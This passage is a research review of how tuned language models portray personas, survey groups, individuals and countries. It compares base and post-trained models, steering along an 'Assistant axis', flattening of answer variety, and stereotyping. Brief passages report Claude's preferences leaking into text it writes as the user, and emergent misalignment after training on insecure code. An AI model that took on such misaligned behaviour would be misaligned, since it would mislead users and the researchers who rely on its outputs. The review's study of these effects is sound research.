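Marks and colleagues report one experiment in which the Assistant's preferences appear to affect what the model writes as the user. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to toss a coin. Heads meant a puzzle about dice, and tails meant a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the message rather than reply to it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

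They call one possible explanation "persona leakage", meaning that the Assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes. They list others too, including that the whole model has taken on the Assistant's preferences. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their theory explains.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal representation of the Assistant in three tuned models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same set of questions as itself and while playing each of 275 characters, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They then subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for the model's ordinary answers, and called the resulting direction the Assistant axis. They could steer a model towards or away from the Assistant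 by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations as it wrote.

They tried steering on 50 roles, such as lawyer and researcher, that the models tended to play while still describing themselves as AI. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it. After a moderate push away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. After a stronger push, it talked about finding the answer that would set you free. Llama and Gemma became theatrical and mystical when pushed to the extreme. Steering a model away from the Assistant therefore helps it take on a role but does not make the portrayal more accurate, since an invented birthplace makes the economist more convincing without showing what economists think.

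When Lu and colleagues steered in the other direction, towards the Assistant, the personas softened. Llama, playing an eco-extremist, had recommended vandalism and cyber attacks, but after the steering it recommended boycotts. A persona of an author who wanted to subjugate women began to offer them education and training. This is direct evidence that a stronger Assistant persona can produce the mildness that critics attribute to training on human approval.

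The axis partly predates post-training. Lu and colleagues took it from tuned models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. When completing a sentence about their job, the steered base models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often as people with a religious purpose. Post-training seems to have made the default a kind of character that the base model could already produce. The experiment does not show which stage of post-training did this, and training on raters' preferences is only one possibility.

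The decisive test of accuracy is whether weakening the Assistant brings a persona closer to a real person. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closest to running this test in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*. They studied models that play the user, which developers use to test assistants cheaply. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same conversations from the user's side and from the assistant's, and took the difference in activations as a user direction. This direction pointed away from most of the 20 assistant-like traits they checked, such as being cooperative. They then steered the model along the user direction while it played students getting help with mathematics, and compared the results with records of real students.

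A language model scored the similarity on a five-point scale. Steering raised the score for writing style from 2.10 to 2.33 but left the score for how the students behaved at 3.13. The table gives the percentage of messages that showed each kind of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Real students | Model without steering | Model with strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 34% | 39% | 57% |
| Misunderstanding | 22% | 4% | 19% |
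| Mistake | 10% | 13% | 25% |
| Clarifying question | 37% | 75% | 73% |

Steering corrected the simulated students' lack of misunderstandings but barely changed their excess of questions. It also made them far too doubtful and error-prone. They resemble a caricature of a struggling student more than the students on record.

Strong steering also made the simulations less like individual students, lowering overall similarity from 3.49 to 3.20 when the prompt included a profile of how a particular student wrote. For these simulated students, profiles helped far more than suppressing the Assistant. Adding a full profile to a prompt that asked the model to reason first raised similarity from 2.57 to 3.43, about seven times the gain from steering a model without a profile. However, steering along a single direction is a crude method, and Jeong and colleagues did not test a base model, so a better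 way of removing the Assistant might still do more.

### Second-hand acting or a plain loss of variety

The two accounts predict different mistakes in a persona. If the Assistant plays every part and its own character shows through, the answers should err towards being too mild and helpful for every group. If post-training only narrows the range of what a model writes, the answers should cluster around each group's most common view, even if that view is harsh, and the same narrowing should appear in tasks with no character to play.

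Some narrowing clearly occurs without the Assistant impersonating anyone, since Jang and colleagues found that tuned models had trouble reproducing a fair coin. The differences between groups also fit narrowing better than they fit the Assistant account. A steady pull towards one character should make Democrats and Protestants sound more alike, but in the comparison by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the tuned models put groups about twice as far apart as they really are. The Assistant account can explain this only by adding that the Assistant plays people as stereotypes. That may be true, but an account that can explain both smaller and larger differences is hard to refute.

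The softened views support the opposite conclusion. Steering towards the Assistant replaced a common harsh opinion with a rare mild one in the eco-extremist's answers, which narrowing alone would not do. But a penalty on harsh answers would have the same effect without involving a character, so the softening cannot show which explanation is right.

A better test would steer a tuned model away from the Assistant in small steps while it answers a survey as members of a group. If the group's real spread of answers returned before the model became theatrical, that would strongly support the Assistant account. If the model fully took on the role but still gave the same answer every time, the narrowing would have to have another cause.

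There is also a way to look inside the model. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, separate a shift in the Assistant's character from damage to the model's ability to keep characters apart. They gave a model 1,000 persona prompts, recorded its activations for each, and calculated the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions the differences between the personas effectively fill:

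$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along one direction. If the personas vary equally along four directions, the ratio is 4, and if nearly all the variation lies along one, it is close to 1. Moving every persona the same distance towards the Assistant leaves the ratio unchanged, because the differences between them stay the same. A uniform shift alone therefore cannot explain a fall in the ratio.

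Costa and Vicente used this measure on models they had trained to write insecure code, which tends to make a model's behaviour worse on unrelated subjects too. In Qwen3 235B, the ratio in the final layer fell by 10.5%, about 7 points more than after the same training on secure code. The personas also chose the ends of the scale more often in questionnaires. With GPT-4o, these answers rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code.

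Even harmless training on secure code made personas less stable. Across four models, it reduced how consistently a persona answered the same question by 60% on average, compared with 75% for training on insecure code. Further training can therefore disturb a persona even when it involves no disapproved content and no rater. This inconsistency is the opposite of the sameness that other researchers found after post-training, so a model can lose accuracy in more than one way.

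These models had all already been through post-training, so the results cannot show what post-training does to the ratio. The closest evidence is from Lu and colleagues, who found that the main differences between characters were almost the same in the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B. This suggests the tuned model can still tell the characters apart. But both versions were processing text that the tuned one had written, and a model may be able to distinguish two characters in text it reads without being able to write them differently.

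## Tuned models tested against the groups and individuals they are told to be

Most people who simulate a survey give a finished assistant a persona prompt and take whatever comes back. Comparing those answers with real people's shows how accurate the personas are, but without a base model alongside it cannot show that training on approval is responsible for the errors. (Where researchers did put base models through similar survey questions, the base models kept more variety but made errors of their own.)

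### Group members and the outsiders who imitate them

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether personas sound like members of a group or like outsiders imitating them, in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. They collected answers from 3,200 people, some answering as themselves and others as members of a group they did not belong to, such as a White person speaking as a Black person. They also told four tuned models from 2023 (Llama 2 Chat, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) to speak from the perspective of somebody with a stated identity living in America. The 16 identities covered race, gender, age and disability. Each model and each set of participants gave 100 answers per identity to each question.

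Everyone answered in their own words, which makes the answers harder to compare than multiple-choice ones. The researchers first deleted words that named the identity, so that a phrase like "as a woman" could not decide the result. They then used six measures to test whether a model's answers were closer to the insiders' or the outsiders'. Two counted shared words and word pairs. Two more compared meaning, using a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers. The last two scored each answer on a five-point scale, for instance for how hard it made life sound.

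Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity for each question. When asked what it is like to have that identity in American society, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two questions about politics, which together gave 48 comparisons per identity, the counts were 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and only 15 for White people. The effect disappeared on narrower tasks, such as explaining whether a message was offensive, where identity made little difference to anyone's answer.

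In one example, GPT-4 had to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, and it began by saying it could not see the crowds at the border. A sighted person imagining blindness might well start there, but a blind voter presumably has views on immigration unrelated to eyesight.

By chance alone, fewer than one comparison in 24 would favour the outsiders, so the high counts are not noise. But they are weaker evidence than they seem, because six measures of the same answers are bound to agree to some extent, and the most striking figure, the one for White people, rests on a single question.

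Wang and colleagues blame the models' training text. Writers rarely state their own race or eyesight, so text that names an identity is often about that group and may well be written by someone outside it. White people in particular seldom mention being White. Names tend to appear next to what people write themselves, so the researchers tried replacing the identity label in the prompt with a name. For Black men and women, names such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to what Black participants had written, although there were exceptions and the answers still did not match. Names helped less for White men and women.

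Raters would push models in the same direction as the text, because most raters are outsiders to any given group, and this experiment cannot separate the two influences. Wizard Vicuna Uncensored comes closest to a control. Its developers had removed moralising answers from its training examples, and it had the same faults, so those answers are not needed to produce them. But it was still a tuned model, and Wang and colleagues explicitly make no claim about training on human feedback. Testing a base model would have helped, because if it also sounded like the outsiders, the text would be enough to explain the fault.

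### Disagreement within a group

The same experiment also measured flattening. The researchers measured how many of an answer's words and word pairs were rare among the other 99 answers, how far apart the answers were in meaning, how much their meanings varied in total, and how many points of the five-point scale they used. For every model, people's answers varied more on nearly all of these measures. In 100 attempts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically chose only three of the five points.

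The models' non-binary personas, for example, often complained that other people ignored their pronouns, as though all non-binary people used the same ones. But one real participant used both he/him and they/them, and another wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as non-binary. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, did not produce such answers. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 was already writing nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

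Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the way models learn to predict text, which they think rewards the likelier answer. This is harder to accept than their account of the outsiders, because text prediction penalises a model for dropping a common answer. If 60% of texts continue with answer A and 40% with B, a model that keeps that split incurs an average penalty of 0.67, whereas one that puts 95% on A incurs 1.23. The comparisons of base and tuned models suggest that flattening comes from post-training, though not from training on approval in particular.

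Multiple-choice surveys show the same loss. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT take on personas and rate how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, but the individual ratings varied too little. The relationships between answers and personal characteristics also differed from those in the human data. *AI-generated survey data*, an online review of such studies, reports that 48% of regression coefficients were wrong, some of them with the opposite sign. Such a coefficient might measure how much warmer Republicans feel towards the police than otherwise similar Democrats do, and researchers often run surveys to estimate differences like this.

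More detailed personas help a little. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared Korean personas with a Korean survey on eight questions. On six of them, at least one simulated demographic group came out near 0% or 100%, while the real groups were far more divided. On a question about environmental priorities, personas described only as Korean citizens all chose the same option. Adding demographic facts lowered the share to 95%, and a full persona lowered it to 90%. In the real survey it was 68%, so even the full personas chose other options only about a third as often as real respondents did.

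### Differences between groups

When every persona gives its group's most common answer, the effect on the gap between groups depends on how members of each group actually answer. The following invented figures show two cases.

| Real share answering yes | Share if each persona gives its group's majority answer | Real gap | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 100% and 0% | 10 points | 100 points |
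| 70% and 55% | 100% and 100% | 15 points | 0 points |

One habit can therefore exaggerate the difference between groups on one question and erase it on another, and recent tests have found both effects. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report by Smith and colleagues (2026), compared high-quality polls with synthetic surveys that used digital twins, which are models told to answer as particular people based on profiles. The synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to the report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*.

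Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others, and they seldom matched the surveys on which groups differed most. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Two models could also misrepresent the same group on the same question in different ways, so a single correction is unlikely to fix them all.

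The most damaging result in that study is that the models' answers for each group were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. Suppose that 52% of men and 48% of women support a policy. The average, 50%, is two points off for each. A model that answers 60% for men and 40% for women has the direction right but is eight points off for each, so the average is a better estimate of either group's actual figure.

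The rule has an unfair advantage because it takes the overall level of support from the survey. A model that answered 62% for men and 58% for women would have the gap right and still lose badly. A model can therefore lose to the average because it is wrong about the whole population, about the groups, or both. But errors about the population cannot explain why the models so rarely identified which groups differed most.

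*Necessary for What?* (2026) uses a fairer standard, comparing eleven models with a reference model that learnt from respondents' own answers. The eleven models mostly preserved group differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes. The reference model recovered most differences of both kinds, though fewer in attitudes. Attitudes are therefore harder to infer from a profile, but the profiles did contain at least some of the necessary information.

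A study of national identity illustrates the difference between plausible and accurate personas. Respondents of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American. Answers from six of the eleven models would have reversed this result. Many readers would probably find the models' version more believable, and a rater might well choose it. *Necessary for What?* suggests a source other than raters, since the pattern also fits associations learnt from text. It adds that the errors were largest for religion in one survey and ethnic origin in another, both among the details privacy law protects most carefully.

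The findings about circumstances do not quite agree. Ratto found that models erased group differences in access to services and other parts of people's lived experience, while *Necessary for What?* found that differences in circumstances mostly survived. Some circumstances may be easier to guess than others. Income and age, for example, predict whether someone owns a home better than whether they could get help when they asked for it.

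Other results do not fit the tendency to give the majority answer. Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome, tested a digital-twin system called THESEUS. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that the model pulled every political group towards an even split, with errors of 13.8 percentage points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. In the Korean study, errors were smallest on a question that divided the personas, as it did real people. Although the overall split was close, the personas put pairs of demographic groups in the right order in only 10 of 22 comparisons, about what chance would produce.

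The argument about approval could explain either exaggerated or compressed differences, depending on whether raters adjust their expectations to the persona, so exaggeration is not by itself evidence of raters' stereotypes. To test the argument, researchers would have to measure what raters reward on a given topic and predict the direction of the error in advance.

A persona prompt may not be worth writing. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026) tested two open-weight chat models on American data from the World Values Survey, using more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. Adding a persona with several attributes did not clearly improve the overall match with respondents' answers and often made it significantly worse. Results for most questions barely changed. The match worsened mainly on a small set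 of questions and for underrepresented groups, who are often the people researchers hope to learn about by adding a persona.

### Digital twins of individuals

If a list of attributes tells a model too little about a person, giving it far more detail might help. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a large study at Columbia University, tested this with Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and much else. Each person spent almost two and a half hours answering. The researchers put a person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt and told the model to respond as that person.

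In an earlier test, these twins were 72% accurate on questions held back from the prompt, or 88% as accurate as the participants were when they answered again. But nobody had compared the twins with simpler personas, and the questions came from well-known studies that might have been in the model's training data. Peng and colleagues therefore invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from sharing news articles to applying for jobs, and gave the twins the same questions. Across the studies, 1,784 people took part.

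To calculate accuracy, the researchers divided the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins', which shows whether the twins of people with higher scores also scored higher.

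| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with the full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

A model can score fairly well in the accuracy column without any information about the person it is imitating. Such a model achieved nearly nine tenths of the full twins' advantage over random numbers, because people's answers tend to cluster and a generic answer is seldom far off. The difference in accuracy between models given 14 facts and those given 500 answers was not statistically significant.

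The full twins did clearly better on correlation, so the extra answers gave the model some information about individuals. It was not much, since a correlation of 0.197 corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people. That figure is an average, and the correlation varied widely across the 164 outcomes. It was positive for 157 of them and significantly so for 97.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The twins varied too little from one another. They also gave stereotyped answers, which were closer to the answers of twins built from demographics alone than to those of the people themselves. Their accuracy differed between groups. They had ideological leanings, such as more favourable views of people and technology. They were also more knowledgeable and rational than their human counterparts.

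Post-training could plausibly contribute to several of these. An assistant's optimism about technology might come from raters' preferences, and its rationality from practice on problems with a correct answer. The experiment cannot test either idea because the model without a persona, which the researchers call the "base" model, is GPT-4.1 with an empty profile and has had the same post-training as the twins.

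Interviews seem to work better than questionnaires, judging by the 85% relative accuracy of Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations. Peng and colleagues object that the data are not public, so outsiders cannot check how much the interviews had already covered the test questions. If someone talked about their church for ten minutes, a simulation can answer a question about religious attendance without much insight into the person.

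The two teams also calculated their correlations differently. Park and colleagues compared answers across questions for each participant, while Peng and colleagues compared them across participants for each question. Suppose one person answers three questions on a seven-point scale with 1, 4 and 7, and another answers 3, 4 and 5. A model that answers 2, 4 and 6 for both correlates perfectly with each person across questions, because its answers reflect which statements people tend to agree with. But it gives both people the same answers, so it captures none of the differences between them. Researchers who want to know how individuals differ need the correlation across people.

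In a revised version of their paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park and colleagues respond to the Columbia results by applying the same five tests to their own simulations. Simulations built from participants' self-reports agreed with the participants 70% to 73% of the time, more often than they agreed with a model that had no information about the person. Simulations built from a persona stereotyped strongly and agreed 75% of the time with a version given only demographics. This is good evidence against the view that tuned models can only produce types of people, because the same kind of model came closer to the individual when it had better information.

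According to *AI-generated survey data*, the interviews gave no advantage when the participants played economic games. The teams also used different material, test questions and models, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between their results is due to interviews. Interviewing the Twin-2K-500 participants and testing the resulting twins on the 19 Columbia studies would help to settle this.

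### Averages, directions and rankings

Tuned models do best on tests that don't require individual personas to be accurate. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans and had GPT-4 simulate the participants' responses. In such an experiment, some people read a message and others do not, and the effect is the difference between their average answers. Across 476 effects, the simulated and real values correlated at 0.85. The correlation was just as high for studies unpublished when the model was trained, so memorization cannot explain it.

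This impressive result is compatible with poor personas, because subtracting one condition from the other removes any error they share. Suppose that a message raises real support for a policy from 40% to 45%, but raises support among the personas from 70% to 80%. The personas are at least 30 points too favourable in both conditions, and the simulated effect is twice the real one, but its direction is right. If the model doubled every effect, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Peng and colleagues list overestimated effects among the known faults of simulated participants.

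A model can also fail to reproduce many individual effects even when the correlation across hundreds of them is high. In the early test of Twin-2K-500, twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects seen in people. Part of the reason may be that classic psychology experiments often depend on mistakes in reasoning, so a model that avoids those mistakes won't show the effect.

Errors for different groups can also cancel out in the overall average. THESEUS was off by 10 to 14 points for each political group but by only 6.6 points for the public as a whole. Suppose 90% of one party and 10% of another, equally large party support a measure. If the personas show 76% and 24%, the estimate for each party is 14 points off, but the estimate of overall support is still correct at 50%. An earlier white paper, summarised in Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, found a similar pattern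 on frequently asked political questions. Overall results were within four points of the real ones, while errors for subgroups averaged ten points and reached 30 for the smallest.

Accuracy also depends on how familiar the question is. THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party voters preferred for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions it was off by up to 12.8 points. Pollsters ask about presidential approval every week and newspapers print the answers, so a model can come close to the poll result without simulating anybody well.

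Adding more personas does not help, because it reduces only random error. When Verasight increased the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell from 6.8 to 6.7 points. With randomly chosen people, the same increase would cut the typical sampling error on an evenly split question from about 2.2 points to 0.7. The Columbia twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. That is roughly the error one would expect from polling eight to ten people, and adding more twins would not reduce it.

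Market research often needs only a ranking, and the project by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive did well at ranking products by average intention to buy. A company can choose the most promising of several toothpastes even if the simulated shoppers overrate them all, provided they overrate each by about the same amount. The model also doesn't need to predict which shoppers like which toothpaste.

This project also found a way to restore some variety. When the researchers asked the models directly for ratings, the spread was unrealistic. So they had each simulated shopper write a short reaction, and used software to compare its meaning with example statements for each point on a five-point scale. The resulting spread was much closer to the human one. Some of the flattening in other studies may therefore come from asking for a number rather than from anything the model has lost. But the software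 gave every reaction a probability for each of the five points, so it could produce a realistic spread even if all the shoppers wrote similar things. One would have to examine the written reactions to find out whether real variety had returned.

Users cannot easily tell from the simulation which of these situations they are in. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a research centre's blog, describes a study in which Jahn and colleagues ran the same survey about plant-based meat in three successive weeks. They compared three human samples with 21 synthetic ones from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini on 123 variables. The synthetic samples could reproduce their own results very well without matching the human results as closely. In the Columbia study, Peng and colleagues asked experts to predict how the twins would perform, and the experts generally failed, so their judgement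 was not a reliable check either.

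## Tuned models asked to speak for a country or culture

Most of the groups in the tests so far were American, and English-language text describes Americans in great detail. A model has less information to draw on when it has to answer as a Jordanian or a Nigerian. To test how well it does, researchers usually take questions from a cross-national survey and compare the model's answers with the answers people gave in each country. They often use the World Values Survey, which has asked representative samples in 120 countries and territories about religion, family, work and politics. Researchers can name the country in the prompt, imply it by asking in the local language, or do both.

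Raters are a bigger worry here than in tests within one country, because they tend to come from few places. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues tested an Anthropic model that had learnt helpfulness mainly from North Americans' judgements. Recruiting raters from other countries solves only part of the problem. For *CARE* (2025), native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese judged answers about their own cultures. Apart from five Japanese workers who had lived abroad, these raters were international students, whose views may differ from those of people who stayed at home.

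Translation is another difficulty because it can slightly change a question's meaning. Many researchers therefore prompt the model only in English, but then compare its answers with those of people who answered in their own languages.

National averages can also mislead. If half of a country answers 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half answers 10, the average is 5.5, the same as in a country split evenly between 5 and 6. A model can match the first country's average by answering 5 or 6, though nobody there gives either answer.

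### Naming the country

Durmus and colleagues collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. They compared the probability the model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. When the prompt mentioned no country, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

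The researchers then asked how someone from a particular country would respond. The model's answers became most similar to those of people in the named country, but it sometimes relied on a stereotype. About 31% of Russians and about 31% of Americans said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. When the prompt named Russia, the model gave that answer a probability of 73.9%. It gave only 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42.1% of Russians chose. In its written reply, it cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Readers might well find that explanation convincing, although Russians were divided in the survey.

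When questions were asked in Russian, Chinese or Turkish without naming a country, the model's answers were not closest to those of people who speak the language. For example, 57% of people in Turkey thought the government should be able to stop calls for violent protest. The model predicted that view when asked in English about someone from Turkey, but when asked in Turkish it defended free speech. A question in Turkish doesn't tell the model to answer as a Turk, so this may not be a failure to portray one.

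Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, measured how much closer a model's answers come to those of a country's people when the prompt names the country. They used ten survey questions with which political scientists map the world's cultures on two axes, one running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. They asked five OpenAI models to answer as an average human being, then as an average human being born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. They repeated this with ten prompt wordings for every model except GPT-3.

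| Model | Average distance from the real country, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

Naming the country cut the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and that country's by about a third, but the effect varied widely by country. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o's default answers were already close to Finland's, so nearly any change would have made them worse. The map also represents each country as a single point, so the test cannot show whether the model would reproduce disagreement among Jordanians.

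Tao and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave much more secular answers than GPT-3, and suggested that the values of human raters might be responsible. They described this as speculation. Their comparison cannot test this explanation because the version of GPT-3 they used, text-davinci-002, was also a tuned model.

### Americans and South Koreans

A study of personality had more favourable results. In *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025) told GPT-4 in August 2023 to play an adult from the United States or South Korea and fill in a ten-item questionnaire. Earlier studies had found that Americans scored higher than South Koreans on all five traits the questionnaire measures. GPT-4 reproduced all five differences when it played Americans in English and Koreans in Korean, with 1,000 simulated people in each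 group.

The researchers also had GPT-4 play both nationalities in the same language, which separates the effect of the country from that of the language. The table gives the American average minus the Korean average, calculated from the scores they report on a scale from 2 to 14.

| Trait | Real people | GPT-4, each nationality in its own language | GPT-4, both in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.14 |
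| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Openness | 2.30 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

When the questionnaire was in English, naming South Korea mostly made the personas less outgoing, by nearly three times the real difference, and hardly changed their conscientiousness or emotional stability. Most of the differences on those two traits appeared only when the questionnaire was in Korean, so GPT-4 may have been responding to the wording as much as to the nationality. The human scores also come from questionnaires in two languages, although earlier researchers thought translation was unlikely to explain the differences between real people.

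GPT-4's personas also varied too little. The standard deviation of conscientiousness scores was 2.64 among real Americans and 0.75 among simulated ones. Cohen's $d$ divides the gap between two groups' means by their standard deviation, so low variation inflates it. The simulated gap in conscientiousness was smaller than the real one in points, but its $d$ was 1.10, compared with 0.56 for the real gap. A researcher who looked only at $d$ would conclude that GPT-4 had exaggerated the difference.

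The simulated scores were too high for both nationalities, by 1.11 points for Americans and 1.70 for Koreans. High scores on these traits are socially desirable, and Niszczota and colleagues think RLHF may have inflated the scores. That would fit the argument about approval, and the larger inflation for Koreans would explain why most of the gaps shrank. But the researchers call this discussion largely speculative, and they did not test a base model. The scores could also be high because people describe themselves and one another favourably in the text models learn from.

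### Newer models

The older findings about prompts largely hold for recent models. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models, covering 13 countries and seven languages. They used each model's answer in English with no country named as the baseline, then measured how much closer four other prompts brought it to the real distribution of answers. One prompt only changed the language. The other three, also in the local language, stated the user's country, told the model to answer as if it came from that country, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer.

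| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The starting distances were between 0.31 and 0.37, so a persona prompt closed 6% to 16% of the gap. These percentages understate the improvement somewhat, because the researchers compared a single answer from the model with a country's whole distribution of answers. If a country splits 60/40 on a yes-or-no question, even the best single answer is 0.40 away. For the same reason, a model scores well by giving the typical answer, and the test cannot detect flattening.

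Three of the four models did better when they predicted an answer than when they played a person, which fits the earlier finding that tuned models estimate people's answers better than they emulate people. The gains were largest on religion and much smaller on trust in institutions and democracy. Answers for Jordan again improved a great deal, while those for Britain, Canada and the United States improved little, and Qwen's predictions for those three countries were worse than its default answers. Models seem to predict the broad contrasts between countries better than the finer ones.

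*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming the country brought open-weight models' answers closer to people's real answers for many countries, as it had for OpenAI's models.

The exact size of any improvement on the cultural map is less certain. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), Nguyen and Ahmad put the same ten questions to 12 models without naming a country. All ten models that answered enough questions landed on the self-expression side of the map, including four Chinese models (Yi and three Qwen models). But changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model, Mistral 7B, by 2.4 units, while naming the country had brought GPT-4o only 0.85 units closer on average. Tao and colleagues varied their wording but kept the tone neutral, so their test could not detect this kind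 of instability.

Differences between personas from different countries also tend to be too small. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, gave six small tuned models the demographic details of real people from 14 countries. They scored how much the answers of two people from different countries typically differed, from 0 for identical answers to 100 for opposite ones. The score was 37.9 for the real people and between 17.5 and 31.2 for the models. But two people from different countries can also disagree for personal reasons, so a model could also score low by making people within each country too similar.

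### Countries before and after tuning

All of those models had been through post-training. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) examines what post-training changes by comparing two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with four assistants that developers had built on them. For three of the assistants, it also tests the version whose only post-training was imitation.

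One test gave models transcripts of a guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and asked them to work out the secret word. The base models got 5% to 8% right, with a gap of about one percentage point between dialects. Training by imitation raised accuracy on all three dialects, but most on American English. In one case accuracy rose by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. The largest gap between dialects in any model was 17.1 points. Training on preferences changed the results much less. This test measured comprehension, but a model that understands Nigerian English poorly will probably write it poorly too.

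Imitation also affected how well the models handled other languages. About 13% of the examples Tülu 2 was trained to imitate were not in English, apparently by accident, and the model improved at answering questions in most of the nine languages tested. Zephyr's examples were 99.9% English, and it got worse in six of the nine languages on the same test.

To compare opinions, Ryan and colleagues asked the models 245 of the questions Durmus and colleagues had collected, again without a persona. They calculated how much more closely each model's answers matched those of Americans than those of people in other countries. From Llama 2 to Llama 2 Chat, this gap grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordanians and from 1.4 to 3.1 for the Chinese. Llama 2's answers were closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' by 2.5 points, but Llama 2 Chat's were closer to Americans' by 3.5. The other assistants shifted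 similarly, but the gaps for Germans and Australians barely changed.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that a base model spreads its answers almost evenly across the options, so it most closely matches the group whose opinions are most divided. This artefact may explain part of this result, and Llama 2's apparent agreement with Nigerians may therefore be weak evidence of what it had learnt about Nigeria.

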